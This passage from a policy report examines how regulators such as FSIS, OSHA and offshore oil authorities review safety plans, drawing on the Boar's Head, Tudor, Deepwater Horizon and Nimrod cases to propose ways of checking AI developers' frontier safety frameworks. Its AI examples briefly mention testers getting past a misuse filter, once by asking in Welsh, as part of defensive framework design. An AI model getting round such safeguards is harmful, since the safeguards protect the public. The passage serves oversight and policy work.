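| A study of a different product, with no explanation of why it applies | Discussion with a supervisor |
| An expert's opinion that refers to no scientific principles or peer-reviewed data | Discussion with a supervisor |
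| A hazard analysis that differs from FSIS's guide | Not enough for noncompliance by itself |

An inspector can cite a plant for having no study, but has to ask a supervisor about a poor one. FSIS says that inspectors are "not tasked with determining the adequacy of the documentation". For example, a beef plant might rely on a study in which a process killed 99.999% of *E. coli* O157:H7 in apple cider. FSIS considers such a study insufficient for beef without further justification. The inspector should notice the mismatch and report it to the supervisor, who can ask the district office to send a specialist.

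This arrangement lets generalists do most of the reading. It also puts the burden of proof on the plant. A critical limit without supporting evidence breaks the rules even if the limit is right, so FSIS doesn't have to show that the meat is dangerous. SB 53, by contrast, requires an AI developer to describe its approach to catastrophic risk but not to keep evidence that the approach works. If California's Attorney General doubted a capability threshold, the state would have to build the case against it.

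Inspectors are more forgiving about lapses in carrying out a plan. Under an FSIS training module, *HACCP Systems and Recall Verification* (2021), an inspector records no violation if the plant found the problem itself, made sure that the product was safe, and corrected the problem, and if no trend is developing. An older training handout, *HACCP* (2008), gives the example of an employee who missed a 9 a.m. check. The plant noticed, used other records to show that the product was safe, and retrained the employee. It had not missed another check in over three months. The inspector should record no violation in this case, but should record one if the same thing had happened several times in a month.

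This leniency makes sense because a plant that feared a citation for every error it found would have a reason to stop looking.

### When the whole system is inadequate

FSIS can also decide that the problem is bigger than one violation. Section 417.6 of the federal meat regulations, which FindLaw's *Inadequate HACCP Systems* (2025) reproduces, gives five grounds on which it may find a HACCP system inadequate:

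- the plan in operation does not meet the regulatory requirements
- staff are not performing the tasks in the plan
- the plant fails to take the corrective actions that the rules require
- the plant is not keeping the required records
- the plant produces or ships adulterated product, which includes contaminated meat.

Only the first of these grounds for a finding of "inadequate" lets an official object that a plan is too weak even when the plant follows it faithfully. Three others concern whether the plant does what it should, and the last concerns the result. The first ground is broad enough for this objection because the requirements include validating the plan and supporting the decisions in it. The roast beef plant would fail on this ground because it measured the temperature of its oven, while the research behind its limit concerned the temperature of the meat.

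Inspectors look for a plan that doesn't meet the rules, for adulterated product, and for a trend in violations. FSIS doesn't set how many incidents make a trend, because plants and plans vary too much. It tells inspectors to read the written descriptions, not just count the records.

An inspector who believes the system is inadequate notifies the district office, which may send the plant a Notice of Intended Enforcement. The plant has three business days to respond. If its answer is poor, or it promises changes and doesn't make them, FSIS can suspend inspection by withdrawing its staff from all or part of the plant. Meat can't legally go on sale without federal inspection, so a suspension stops production. FSIS can act without notice if the plant has already shipped adulterated product.

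### What the specialists do

The specialists are Enforcement, Investigations and Analysis Officers, and their in-depth review is called a food safety assessment. A district office orders one when a check of the plant's record suggests one is needed. Under FSIS's *Food Safety Assessment Methodology* (2024), the officer has seven production days for the work in the plant, which includes watching staff as well as reading documents. The assessment can lead to no action, noncompliance records, or enforcement. The officer also writes down "vulnerabilities", which are weaknesses that break no rule but could make the food less safe.

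Unlike the resident inspector, the officer has to judge the quality of the evidence. Much of this concerns validation, which has two parts.

**Design.** The officer checks whether the study behind a control used a suitable method, showed a large enough reduction in the hazard, and closely matches the plant's product and process. The plant must also use the study's critical operating parameters, the conditions on which the result depends. For example, if researchers achieved the required 6.5-log reduction in a humid oven, a plant that copies their time and temperature but uses a dry oven needs further evidence that its own process works.

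**Execution.** During its first 90 calendar days under the plan, the plant collects data on whether it achieves those conditions. FSIS equates this period to about 60 production days at a large plant and at least 13 at a small one. Measurements of time, temperature and humidity are enough if the science is sound and the plant follows it exactly. If the plant departs from the study, the officer also looks for microbiological results.

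An AI developer could face the same two questions about a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. A published study might show that this kind of filter works on another company's model. The developer would still need to show that the attackers in the study were as skilled as the ones it worries about, and that the filter works as well on the developer's own model.

The officer also reads the plant's records for 13 production days, chosen at random from the previous 60. If staff skipped a check on three of those 60 days, the chance that the sample misses all three is

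(47 × 46 × 45) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 47%.

If they skipped it on ten days, the chance that none of those days is in the sample is about 7%. The sample will therefore usually reveal a bad habit but often miss an occasional lapse. A design fault, such as measuring the oven instead of the meat, appears in every day's records, so a reader who knows why the measurement is wrong can find it in a single day's records.

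### An example: relying on cleaning

Suppose a plant cooks, slices and packs turkey breasts. Cooking kills *Listeria monocytogenes*, but the bacterium can live on a slicer and get back onto the meat. The plant decides that recontamination is not reasonably likely to occur because it cleans and sanitises the slicing room every night, so it sets no critical control point for *Listeria* after cooking. In its *Listeria* guideline, FSIS (2012) allows plants to prevent the bacterium through a sanitation programme instead of the HACCP plan.

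This decision deserves a close look, because it removes a hazard from the part of the plan with the strictest rules. To support it, the plant should have:

- a written programme that covers every surface the turkey touches and states how often staff clean it
- scientific support showing that the sanitiser kills *Listeria* at the concentration and contact time the plant uses
- data showing that its staff achieve that concentration and time
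- daily cleaning records, and swab results showing that the programme keeps working
- instructions for what to do if staff skip the cleaning or a swab finds *Listeria*.

A small paperwork error doesn't invalidate the decision. FSIS gives the example of a plant that keeps its coolers below 35°F to stop bacteria growing. On two days an employee left some information out of the temperature log, but nothing suggested that the coolers had warmed up, so the plant still complied. FSIS is stricter when the missing document is the plant's reason for believing its beef is safe, as when a plant says *E. coli* is unlikely because every lot arrives with a laboratory certificate, and then grinds a lot without one.

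If the turkey plant had patchy cleaning records and no swab results, the inspector would raise this with the supervisor, who might call in a specialist. Once either of them concluded that the programme no longer supported the decision, the inspector would write a noncompliance record. The plant would have to reassess its hazard analysis and produce data to support its next decision. If *Listeria* had reached the turkey, the inspector would also hold the affected product unless the plant could show that it was safe. The plant would then usually have to control *Listeria* in the HACCP plan itself.

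FSIS faced such a case at a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar’s Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), liverwurst from the plant caused a 2024 outbreak in which 61 people fell ill and 10 died. The plant relied on sanitation alone to control *Listeria* after cooking, and FSIS named inadequate sanitation as a notable contributing factor.

When FSIS (2024) planned its assessment of the plant that July, it counted 35 noncompliance records from the previous six months. They described meat residue on equipment, mould, insects and dripping condensation. But the plant's rate of violations related to public health was 1.47%, below the 2.49% that triggers an early warning, and all the government's product samples from those months were acceptable.

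Specialists had also assessed the plant in September 2022. They found that its *Listeria* monitoring plan left out some surfaces that touched food, and inspectors issued noncompliance records. Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning and so isn't neutral, quotes the assessment in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?* as concluding that "No follow up visit is necessary."

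FSIS's instructions treat repeated failure to carry out a hygiene programme as a sign that the plant lacks support for relying on it. Inspectors made the plant restore sanitary conditions after each violation, but together the violations were a reason to question whether sanitation alone was enough. FSIS has since told supervisors to visit in person within 30 days if an assessment finds systemic problems that don't lead to enforcement.

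### When auditors checked the inspectors

Auditors from the USDA Office of Inspector General had already tested how well inspectors review plans. For *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point Implementation at Very Small Plants* (2005), they visited 15 plants with fewer than 10 employees or less than $2.5 million in annual sales and read all 36 of their HACCP plans. At nine plants, they found faults in the plans or in how the plants monitored their control points. Over a year, inspectors at the 15 plants had written a total of one noncompliance record for a fault in a plan.

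Many of the faults could be found by reading patiently, without scientific expertise. Six plants had left at least one step on their flowchart out of the hazard analysis, and one of them had skipped four steps for its turkey and pork products, including brine mixing. Three plants had not said whether certain hazards were likely, and two had not reassessed their plans when they should have. The inspectors were therefore struggling even to judge whether plans were complete, which is much easier than judging whether they are adequate.

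The auditors found several causes:

- FSIS told inspectors to review plans at least once a year or when they moved to a new plant, but its scheduling system didn't list this as a task. One inspector had been at a plant for over a year without reading its plan.
- Some inspectors lacked training or experience. One had missed HACCP training because of a long illness.
- A contractor without the required training had written the plans for two of the plants, and said that the business served more than 100 others.
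- Supervisors' reviews of inspectors did not reveal the problem. One supervisor praised an inspector's "tight inspection regime" at a plant where the inspector had written no noncompliance records all year because he thought they did no good. Specialists had found 13 HACCP faults there.

FSIS objected that 15 plants were less than 0.3% of the country's small and very small plants. The auditors had also deliberately chosen a mix of troubled and satisfactory plants, so the sample does not show that 60% of all such plants had faulty plans. The auditors replied that FSIS's own reports on hundreds of plants showed similar problems. The sample is better evidence about the reviewers than about the plants, because inspectors and specialists had examined the same plants and reached very different results. But even the specialists missed problems. They spent eight days at one plant, and their report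 did not mention that its hazard analysis failed to fully address hazards at two steps, one of them in beef slaughter.

The Inspector General recommended scheduling the review of plans as a specific task. FSIS replied that this was "neither necessary nor practical" because inspectors reviewed plans continually, but the auditors rejected that answer. FSIS now schedules the task every quarter. This suggests that an AI regulator's general duty to monitor frameworks is likely to go undone unless someone has a deadline for reading them.

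### Who reads the plan before work starts?

FSIS does all this reading while the plant is operating. When it adopted HACCP in 1996, it chose not to approve plans in advance, though it does make a limited check at the start. According to the 2008 training handout, a plant could not begin production under a new plan that failed a basic checklist. OSHA doesn't approve chemical plants' hazard analyses beforehand either. Employers keep them on site, and OSHA normally reads them only when it inspects.

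This takes the regulator little work at the start, but a bad plan can operate for years before anyone competent reads it. At the time of the 2005 audit, FSIS had about 7,400 inspectors for some 6,200 plants, and fewer than half of the plants had received an in-depth review. Excluding travel, sampling and writing up, one officer spending seven days at each plant every year would take about 43,400 officer-days, or roughly 200 full-time officers, which is under 3% of the number of inspectors FSIS had.

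The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires around 12,000 American sites that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to submit a risk management plan and update it at least every five years. The EPA checks each submission mainly for completeness, which software can largely do, so each check costs little. It can also audit plans for adequacy and demand revisions, but it audits only some. The filing gives officials a list of sites and a document to start from, but they can't judge from it whether the company has considered every hazard. A fertiliser depot in West, Texas, had filed a plan for its ammonia, but its ammonium nitrate exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people. Ammonium nitrate was not on the EPA's list, so a plan could have met every requirement without mentioning it.

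After the Boar's Head outbreak, FSIS planned to decide whether plants that make ready-to-eat food should routinely submit all the microbial data they use to support their HACCP systems, according to Food Safety Magazine.

Offshore oil operators in Britain and Australia must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough, and have a regulator accept it before they start. Britain introduced this system after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. The operator of a new British production platform must normally submit its case at least six months before operations begin, and pays for the time officials spend assessing it. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, has 90 days to decide on a new facility's safety case and 30 days for a revision, or must explain why it needs longer. Industry levies fund NOPSEMA, which has more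 than 100 staff for roughly 150 facilities, although they also carry out inspections and oversee wells and environmental plans.

If officials must accept a plan before work starts, somebody qualified has to read every plan, and the operator loses money until its argument convinces them. Officials still have to return to the plan later, because some evidence appears only after work starts. A meat plant collects the second part of its validation evidence during its first 90 days of production, and an AI developer learns some of the ways people misuse a model only after release.

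A common objection is that approval makes the regulator share the blame for an accident. If a platform blows up, the operator can point to the official who accepted its safety case. The official may also be slow to admit that an accepted plan was bad, and managers may stop looking for hazards once they have approval. British regulators speak of "accepting" a safety case rather than approving it, partly to make clear that the operator remains responsible for safety.

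In American law, the government usually doesn't have to pay damages when a regulator follows its own procedure and makes a defensible mistake. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine sued over the government's decision to license it. The Supreme Court let the family pursue their claim that officials had issued the licence without receiving test data that the rules required, but said that the law protects officials' policy judgments.

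An agency that approves plans can face public anger, but so can one that refuses to. Marler accused FSIS of being "asleep at the switch" even though it had not approved Boar's Head's sanitation programme in advance. A more serious worry is that officials will defend their own decisions. One remedy is to have one person accept a plan and another review it later, as FSIS does when it sends a specialist to a plant that the resident inspector has passed.

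Cost is a weaker objection for AI than for meat, because only a handful of companies write frontier frameworks and a small expert team could read them all. Time is a bigger problem, because six months is a long wait in an industry that replaces its models within months. A regulator could reduce the delay by accepting the framework rather than each model. It would then make a new decision only when the developer wanted to change the framework materially, with a deadline like Australia's 30 days. SB 53 only requires a developer to publish and justify such a change, while under an acceptance rule the developer would need the regulator's agreement first.

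## How to recognise a boilerplate plan

Boilerplate is generic text that could appear in any firm's plan and commits this firm to nothing specific. Reading every plan before work starts does little good if the reader can't tell boilerplate from the firm's own thinking. Somebody competent usually wrote the original text, so boilerplate is often accurate and well written, which makes it harder to spot than carelessness.

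### Where generic plans come from

Sometimes the regulator supplies the text. FSIS paid a contractor to write 13 generic HACCP models for different kinds of meat processing and released them in April 1997, nine months before the largest plants had to comply. The contractor worked from a scientific advisory committee's account of HACCP rather than from FSIS's own regulation, so the models didn't quite match the regulation. FSIS accepted them knowing they would need significant revision.

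FSIS and the industry then disagreed about what the models were for. A coalition of trade associations sent in a large package of comments, and FSIS answered in a letter at the front of its *Guidebook for the Preparation of HACCP Plans* (1999). FSIS wrote that a plant could not meet the law by copying a model, and that the models weren't ideal teaching materials either. Their purpose was to send readers back to the regulations. FSIS imagined a three-person team at a very small plant, with only one member who had taken a course. The team would start writing its own plan, then consult the model when it began to wonder whether it was doing it correctly.

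Timothy Freier, who ran training at a food-testing company, told a conference in June 2000 that food companies too often based their food-safety plans on generic models or took critical limits from dissimilar products. In remarks carried by Food Engineering's *HACCP Under the Microscope* (2003), he said that a hazard analysis in practice often meant filling in a worksheet during a brainstorming session.

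Boilerplate plans also come from consultants. In the 2005 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, two plants had used an untrained contractor. Their managers said the contractor spent one day walking through the plant and then mailed back a plan. The auditors thought the managers didn't know what was in their plans. At one plant, nobody was monitoring any of the three control points, and many logs had the initials of an employee who had left three months earlier.

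Firms also produce generic plans because somebody rewards them for having a document. The Press Herald reported that oil companies filed their spill plans with their drilling permit applications. Freier complained that food processors had set off a flurry of "half-way HACCPs" by demanding HACCP plans from their suppliers.

Enforcement can make plans thinner still. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation of the Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point System* (2000) examined 57 plans at 15 plants, some of which had used HACCP voluntarily before the law required it. Once it did, plants generally cut the number of control points, often to one per plan. FSIS staff believed that the plants wanted less oversight, since inspectors monitored only the controls listed in a plan. Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts this behaviour. But most plants were running more controls than they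 had written down, so having a thin plan did not necessarily make a plant dangerous.

### The butcher's plan

In September 2005, cooked meat from John Tudor and Son, a butcher's firm in Bridgend, caused a large outbreak of *E. coli* O157 in South Wales. In *E. coli O157 outbreaks in the United Kingdom* (2014), Hugh Pennington, the microbiologist who chaired the public inquiry, counts 118 confirmed and 39 probable cases, mostly schoolchildren. A five-year-old boy, Mason Jones, died.

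The owner, William Tudor, had a HACCP plan, as the law required. In it he claimed that the business had won hygiene awards and had completely separate areas for raw and cooked meat. Powell's *E.coli butcher lied about his hygiene awards* reports that an official of Britain's Food Standards Agency told the inquiry both claims were false. A handwriting expert found that somebody had filled in the cleaning records in batches rather than daily or weekly.

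The factory used one vacuum-packing machine for both raw and cooked meat. According to barfblog's *E. coli butcher played Russian Roulette with school meals*, food safety consultant Brian Curtis compared this to Russian roulette and testified that the plan was neither valid nor safe. *E. coli butcher failed to follow food safety rules*, also from barfblog, reports that one council officer admitted taking at "face value" the manager's explanation of how staff would clean the machine.

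Pennington concluded that the plan was invalid and in places "positively inaccurate and misleading", as quoted in The Independent's *One butcher to blame for fatal E.coli outbreak*. He put the responsibility squarely on Tudor, who received a 12-month prison sentence. But according to Food Manufacture's *Food inspection failures allowed Wales E.coli outbreak* (2009), he also found fundamental flaws in the plan that inspectors should have noticed. The Food Standards Agency's *Food and feed law enforcement in Wales* (2019) later found that councils had embedded his recommendations in their procedures, although some had departed from them.

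A good butcher's plan should include separate areas for raw and cooked meat, so Tudor's false claim to have them would have reassured anyone who read the plan without visiting the premises. Tudor's plan was worse than generic, but it shows that generic text is risky because a firm may copy an excellent description of good practice that has nothing to do with the firm.

### Walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

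The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and starting the largest oil spill in US history. Eight weeks later, members of Congress compared the spill plans of BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell (transcript in House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future*, 2010).

One contractor, The Response Group, had written all five plans. Each ran to more than 500 pages, and Representative Ed Markey put the overlap at 90%. Four of the plans dealt with protecting walruses, which have not lived in the Gulf for three million years. Three listed a phone number for an expert who had died in 2005, four years before at least one of those plans was filed.

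The executives agreed that the walruses were out of place. Rex Tillerson of ExxonMobil explained that they came from a broader study of marine mammals, and that regulations prescribed much of what the plans contained. John Watson of Chevron also pointed to government guidelines. So the regulator probably bore some of the blame for the copying, and Wolfarth noted that the Department of the Interior had approved the plans.

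The instructions for an undersea blowout were a more serious failing than the walruses that made the headlines, since a superfluous page about walruses doesn't cause a spill. Representative Henry Waxman read out BP's and ExxonMobil's versions, which matched except for the company's name and one other word. If nobody could shut off the oil, each company would activate its spill response plan and "assemble a team of technical experts". The instructions referred back to the plan they were part of, and left the company to find people who knew what to do after the blowout had begun.

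The companies also relied on the same clean-up contractor and the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi. Each plan might look adequate alone, but two companies with spills at the same time would have needed the same supplies. Only someone who read the plans side by side would notice this.

If 90% of a 500-page plan is standard, about 50 pages are left for material specific to the company. Representative Bart Stupak said ExxonMobil's plan differed from the others mainly in its 40-page appendix on dealing with the media, which included 13 prewritten press releases. The plan had nine pages on removing oil.

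Markey introduced a bill, which never became law, to make companies update their plans (Markey's office, *Markey Bill to Force Oil Companies to Relocate Walruses*, 2010). Three days later he, Waxman and Stupak wrote to the other four companies for more information (Markey's office, *Waxman, Markey, Stupak Question Oil Companies on Spill Response Plans*, 2010). In July those four companies announced a $1 billion system for containing undersea blowouts, which was more useful than any rewriting of their plans would have been.

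### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a long-serving patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, reported in 2009 that escaped fuel had probably reached a hot air duct, and that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger.

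The Nimrod Review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the job as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed the work over, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The Ministry and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, let the project close without checking the work properly.

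The reasoning in this safety case was generic, because "it has been fine so far" could be said of any ageing aircraft that had not yet crashed. A search for duplicated text would have missed this, since nobody had copied the document from another aircraft's safety case. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter documents, written by people who know the aircraft. The Ministry set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010.

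### Four tests

One sign of boilerplate is that a rival could use the sentence unchanged. Any oil company could adopt the blowout instruction that BP and ExxonMobil shared. A specific plan might instead include a sentence like this invented one: "If the valve on our Well 7 fails, the drillship we keep at Port Fourchon can begin a relief well within six days." A rival could make the same commitment only if it had its own drillship ready.

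A computer can do much of this work by replacing company names with a blank and then looking for matches. But some sentences ought to match, since two plants that cook the same roast beef may both properly hold it at 155°F for 22 seconds. The official should look for matches in passages that ought to differ, such as local conditions, equipment and the reasons for a decision. This test won't catch lies that are specific to one firm, such as the hygiene awards Tudor claimed.

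*Does the hazard lead to a control, a measurable limit and a named action?* A bad entry for a sausage plant might read, "Metal may enter the meat during grinding, and staff follow good manufacturing practices to prevent this." The reader learns what the hazard is but not what anyone will do about it. In the 2000 audit, nine plants relied on ordinary operating procedures in this way instead of setting control points.

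FSIS's own model for pork sausage, which the auditors reproduced, has a much better entry. Magnets on the production line catch the metal, and no particle may exceed 1/32 of an inch (0.8 mm). Maintenance staff check the magnets every two hours, and quality staff test them twice a shift by sending through a sample that contains metal. If the magnets fail, a supervisor sets aside the affected sausage, and it goes past working magnets and a metal detector before it leaves the plant. So a good entry can come from a template if the plant has the magnets it describes.

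The Nimrod safety case would have failed this test because it left hazards "open" with a note about further work. Such an entry identifies a hazard but doesn't show that anyone has dealt with it.

*Could any observation show that the developer broke its promise?* A developer might write, "We will not deploy a model if its risks are unacceptable." To show a breach, an official would have to prove what the developer found unacceptable. A better version would be, "We will not release the model if outside testers, given two weeks, get a usable answer to any of our 50 restricted biology questions." An official could then prove a breach by showing that the testers' notes recorded a usable answer and that the developer released the model afterwards.

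It helps to write down what would count as a breach of the plan and who could observe it. Strong language doesn't show that a plan is strict. One meat plant in the 2000 audit promised "zero tolerance" for a certain fault, but its plan allowed three occurrences before anyone had to act.

A promise can pass this test and still be badly wrong. BP stated that it could handle a spill of 250,000 barrels a day. At the time of the hearing, perhaps 40,000 barrels a day were leaking and BP was capturing about 15,000. Congress could show that the promise was wrong because BP had given a specific figure.

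*Has the plan changed after incidents?* A developer that writes "We regularly review this framework in the light of experience" promises to learn but doesn't show that it has. One that has learned could write, "In May a tester got past our filter by asking in Welsh, so we now test every filter in 12 languages." An official can check for such changes by comparing dated versions of the plan with a list of incidents. The list should include other firms' incidents, because otherwise a firm with a clean record could pass this check without ever updating its plan.

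Tudor's vacuum packer fails this test badly. In 1996, meat from another butcher, in Wishaw, Scotland, caused an *E. coli* O157 outbreak that directly killed 17 people. Investigators found the outbreak strain on that butcher's vacuum packer, and a later inquiry criticised the lack of separate packers for raw and cooked meat. Pennington investigated that outbreak too, and his recommendations led to licensing for butchers and a £19 million programme to speed up HACCP. Nine years after Wishaw, Tudor, who had a licence and a HACCP plan, was still putting raw and cooked meat through one machine.

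Changes to a plan can be cosmetic or can weaken it. The official should check whether the new sentence would have prevented the incident that prompted it.

### When a template is a good thing

Wolfarth was scathing about the walruses but saw nothing fundamentally wrong with companies planning similar responses to similar disasters. If Chevron knows how to stop a spill, it should tell Shell. Tillerson also said the similarity should surprise nobody, according to Oil Watchdog's *Final Thoughts* (2010).

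The case for templates is strong for small firms. A butcher with six employees has no microbiologist and may write a much worse plan without a model. One adviser quoted in The National Provisioner urges small processors to join their trade association partly because it has "tons of model plans". The 2000 audit supports this advice. FSIS's model for fully cooked products had seven control points, while most plants making such products had one or two. One plant had none for its pork sausage, for which the model listed six, and it had failed two rounds of *Salmonella* tests before passing the third. More control points don't automatically make food safer, but those plants would have done better to copy the models.

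Templates also make plans easier to compare. If every plan uses the same headings and units, an official can see which firm checks its magnets every two hours and which checks them once a week.

The small-firm argument mostly does not apply to the AI developers that California regulates, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue can pay people to think about its own models. The argument is somewhat stronger in Europe, where the duties depend on computing power rather than revenue and can apply to smaller companies.

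Being able to compare plans matters more for AI than for meat, because there are so few AI developers that one official could read every framework. California's ten topics already provide common headings, but common units would help more. If each developer reported how often the same set of attacks got past its safeguards, the official could compare the results directly. Developers can also reasonably describe a good test method in identical words, as long as each reports its own results and explains why the method suits its model.

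Sharing the list of hazards is riskier. Suppose five developers each analyse their hazards independently, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular danger. The chance that all five overlook it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all copy a list by a better analyst, who has only a 5% chance of overlooking it, each developer's list improves, but the chance that all five overlook the danger rises to 1 in 20. Real developers are less independent than this because they share staff and read the same research, but copying still makes it more likely that they all overlook the same danger.

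If developers write their lists independently, the same figures give a 67% chance that at least one of the five overlooks the danger, and one careless developer may be enough for a catastrophe. But another developer has almost certainly spotted it, so an official who compares the lists can make any developer that missed it add it. The official therefore wants developers to work separately first and copy from each other afterwards, which is the order FSIS had in mind for its three-person team. This is difficult when frameworks are published, because a developer can read its rivals' before writing its own. For a new kind of model, though, a regulator could ask every developer for a list of hazards by the same date, and publish the lists only once it had them all.

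## What inspection adds to reading the plan

If every developer submits a list of hazards, an official can see which hazards each company has considered, but the list is poor evidence that anyone acts on it. William Tudor's plan described separate areas for raw and cooked meat, but anyone who walked through the factory could have seen that there were none.

A visit can show whether records match practice. The meat rules require employees to make each entry at the time of the event. An inspector who arrives at two o'clock and finds the three o'clock temperature already in the log knows that the entry was made up, which someone reading the completed log later could not tell. A visit can also show whether staff understand the plan. A worker might take a temperature on schedule and record it correctly, but always choose the smallest piece on the rack because it is the easiest to reach. Finally,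 a visit can show that conditions have changed since the plan was written, as when a refinery pushes more oil through the same pipes without revising its hazard analysis.

### Following one batch

Besides reviewing the hazard analysis each quarter, FSIS inspectors routinely perform the HACCP verification task, in which they check whether the plant follows its plan. *HACCP Verification Task* (2017), an FSIS training module, includes an exercise about a plant that cooks turkey bologna to a critical limit of 160°F (71°C). The smokehouse operator must measure the temperature of a piece from the top, middle and bottom of every rack and record all three readings.

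After picking a batch, the inspector reads the plan, even if she read it last week, because the plant can change it without telling her. She should be able to picture what happens at the control point, and if she can't, she asks the managers to explain. She should ask about even a word like "hourly", because a plant might mean eight, nine and ten o'clock, or once at any time within each clock hour, so that checks at 8:00 and 9:59 would both count.

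Then she reads the log, watches the operator, or does both. Occasionally she takes a temperature herself with the plant's own thermometer. If that thermometer reads five degrees too high, her figure will match the operator's and both will be wrong, so she also has to check that the plant calibrates its instruments. She looks at how the plant handled any reading below the limit, and at the hygiene programmes that the plan relies on. The plant must review all the records for a batch before shipping it, and she can't close the task until that review is done. Salami sticks take four or five weeks to dry, so she may end up reading records of work she never saw.

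Many violations are simple mismatches between the plan and what the plant does. The plan requires three samples and the worker takes one, or it requires hourly checks and the log has one every two hours. The inspector writes a noncompliance record, holds the product if necessary, and alerts the district office if unsafe meat may already have left the plant.

FSIS also counts it as noncompliance when a plant follows its monitoring procedure perfectly but the inspector finds an undercooked piece that the operator would never have selected. This compliance check also gives evidence about whether the plan is adequate, because the procedure may be sampling the wrong pieces. But the inspector has to measure something that the plan doesn't tell the plant to measure. At the roast beef plant that set its limit for the oven, an inspector who read the oven's gauge would get the same figure as the log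 and pass the plant.

### Refineries before and after Texas City

OSHA has no resident inspectors at refineries, so it has to decide which ones to visit. Before 2005, it inspected process safety at hardly any of them.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They kept pumping flammable liquid into a tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people in and around trailers that BP had placed nearby for contractors, and injured about 180. Under the written procedure, operators were supposed to fill the tower only partway, and nobody could have learned from it that they had routinely overfilled the tower during earlier start-ups.

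The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, found that OSHA had carried out nine comprehensive process safety inspections in the previous ten years, none at a refinery. OSHA chose workplaces for planned inspections largely by their injury rates. These mostly reflect falls and cuts, so a refinery could have a low injury rate and still be at high risk of an explosion. The comprehensive inspections, which were open-ended reviews of a site's whole safety programme, also took a highly trained team weeks or months.

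In June 2007 OSHA started a national emphasis programme for refineries because, it said, no other industry had had as many fatal or catastrophic releases of dangerous chemicals since the PSM rule came out. The programme replaced the open-ended review with lists of specific questions, and a "no" normally led to a citation. OSHA published one list but kept another secret and changed it from time to time, so that refineries couldn't prepare only for the questions they expected. Team leaders needed training in chemical process safety and experience in the industry. OSHA warned inspectors that refineries often had extensive paperwork but put it into practice badly, and told them to compare the paperwork with what the refinery did.

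These inspections each took about 1,000 staff hours and found about 11 violations on average, according to the Chemical Safety Board. California, which runs its own workplace inspections, made three planned visits to Chevron's refinery in Richmond between 2006 and August 2012. The visits took 150 hours in total and led to no citations. That August, a corroded pipe at the refinery ruptured and caught fire. One case doesn't prove that longer inspections prevent accidents, but an average of 50 hours per visit is very little time to examine a site that size.

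The most common citations concerned written safety information, hazard analyses, operating procedures, the upkeep of equipment, and the management of changes. Some refiners contested theirs in court. Many of the faults that OSHA describes were ones that a reader at a desk would probably have missed:

- Diagrams of pipes and instruments were out of date, or the labels on the equipment didn't match them. A hazard analysis team working from a wrong diagram analyses a plant that doesn't exist.
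- Hazard analysis teams had recommended improvements that nobody had made or formally rejected, in many cases for more than five years. One recommendation was to study how pushing more oil through a crude unit would affect its pressure relief system.
- Some analyses failed to consider whether a control room or break room would survive an explosion nearby.
- To reach one bypass valve, a worker had to crawl across a pipe rack. Elsewhere operators had to do several sums in their heads while an unrealistic number of alarms went off at once.

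The PSM rule requires a hazard analysis to cover "human factors", or how well the equipment suits the people who use it. Very few refineries had left the topic out. Most citations on human factors were for specific problems the analysis had overlooked, like the valve behind the pipe rack. Because the documents covered the required topic, inspectors had to look at the equipment to see that the analyses were inadequate.

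### The Boar's Head plant in Jarratt

Meat inspectors visit far more often than OSHA does, which makes the 2024 *Listeria* outbreak harder to explain. Virginia's agriculture department inspected the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt on FSIS's behalf, under an arrangement that Congress created in 1962. State inspectors had the same training and followed the same instructions as federal ones. In the six months to 18 July 2024, they carried out 1,048 inspection tasks, about 40 a week.

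Inspectors recorded 69 violations at the plant between August 2023 and August 2024, according to Meat+Poultry (2025). The Week (2024) counted 57 separate days with problems, including "blood in puddles on the floor" and a rancid smell in a cooler. On nine dates between February and July 2024, inspectors found meat residue on equipment before the day's work began, when it should have been clean. Notes of weekly meetings with the plant also mention poor conditions and plans to hire more cleaners.

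The plant had had these problems before. The specialists who assessed it in September 2022 found residue on food-contact surfaces that the plant had already checked and declared ready. They also found condensation, leaking pipes, and holes in the walls and floors. Beach (2026) reported in *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded outbreak* that more records of violations at the plant had come to light.

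FSIS opened its investigation of the outbreak on 12 July 2024. On 25 July, Maryland's health department confirmed *Listeria monocytogenes* in an unopened package of the plant's liverwurst, and FSIS stopped the liverwurst line. Four days later, genetic sequencing matched the bacteria to the outbreak, and FSIS stopped production at the whole plant. Boar's Head eventually recalled more than 7 million pounds (about 3,200 tonnes) of meat. Of the 61 people who fell ill, 60 went to hospital and 10 died. The median age of the patients was 78.

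Boar's Head closed the plant in September 2024. When it announced the reopening, FSIS took over inspection from the state and promised 90 days of closer monitoring, Food Safety Magazine reported.

### Why nobody called the system inadequate

Before people fell ill, nobody reported that the Jarratt plant's whole system was inadequate, and no administrative enforcement action was on record for the previous six months.

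Part of the explanation is that inspectors closed violations one at a time. Boar's Head said in its defence that its staff had immediately addressed "each and every issue" that inspectors raised. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why meat residue kept coming back. FSIS's review concluded that inspectors need the "ability and tools to recognize patterns". Calling the system inadequate can also lead to a factory closing, so inspectors probably found it easier to write another record.

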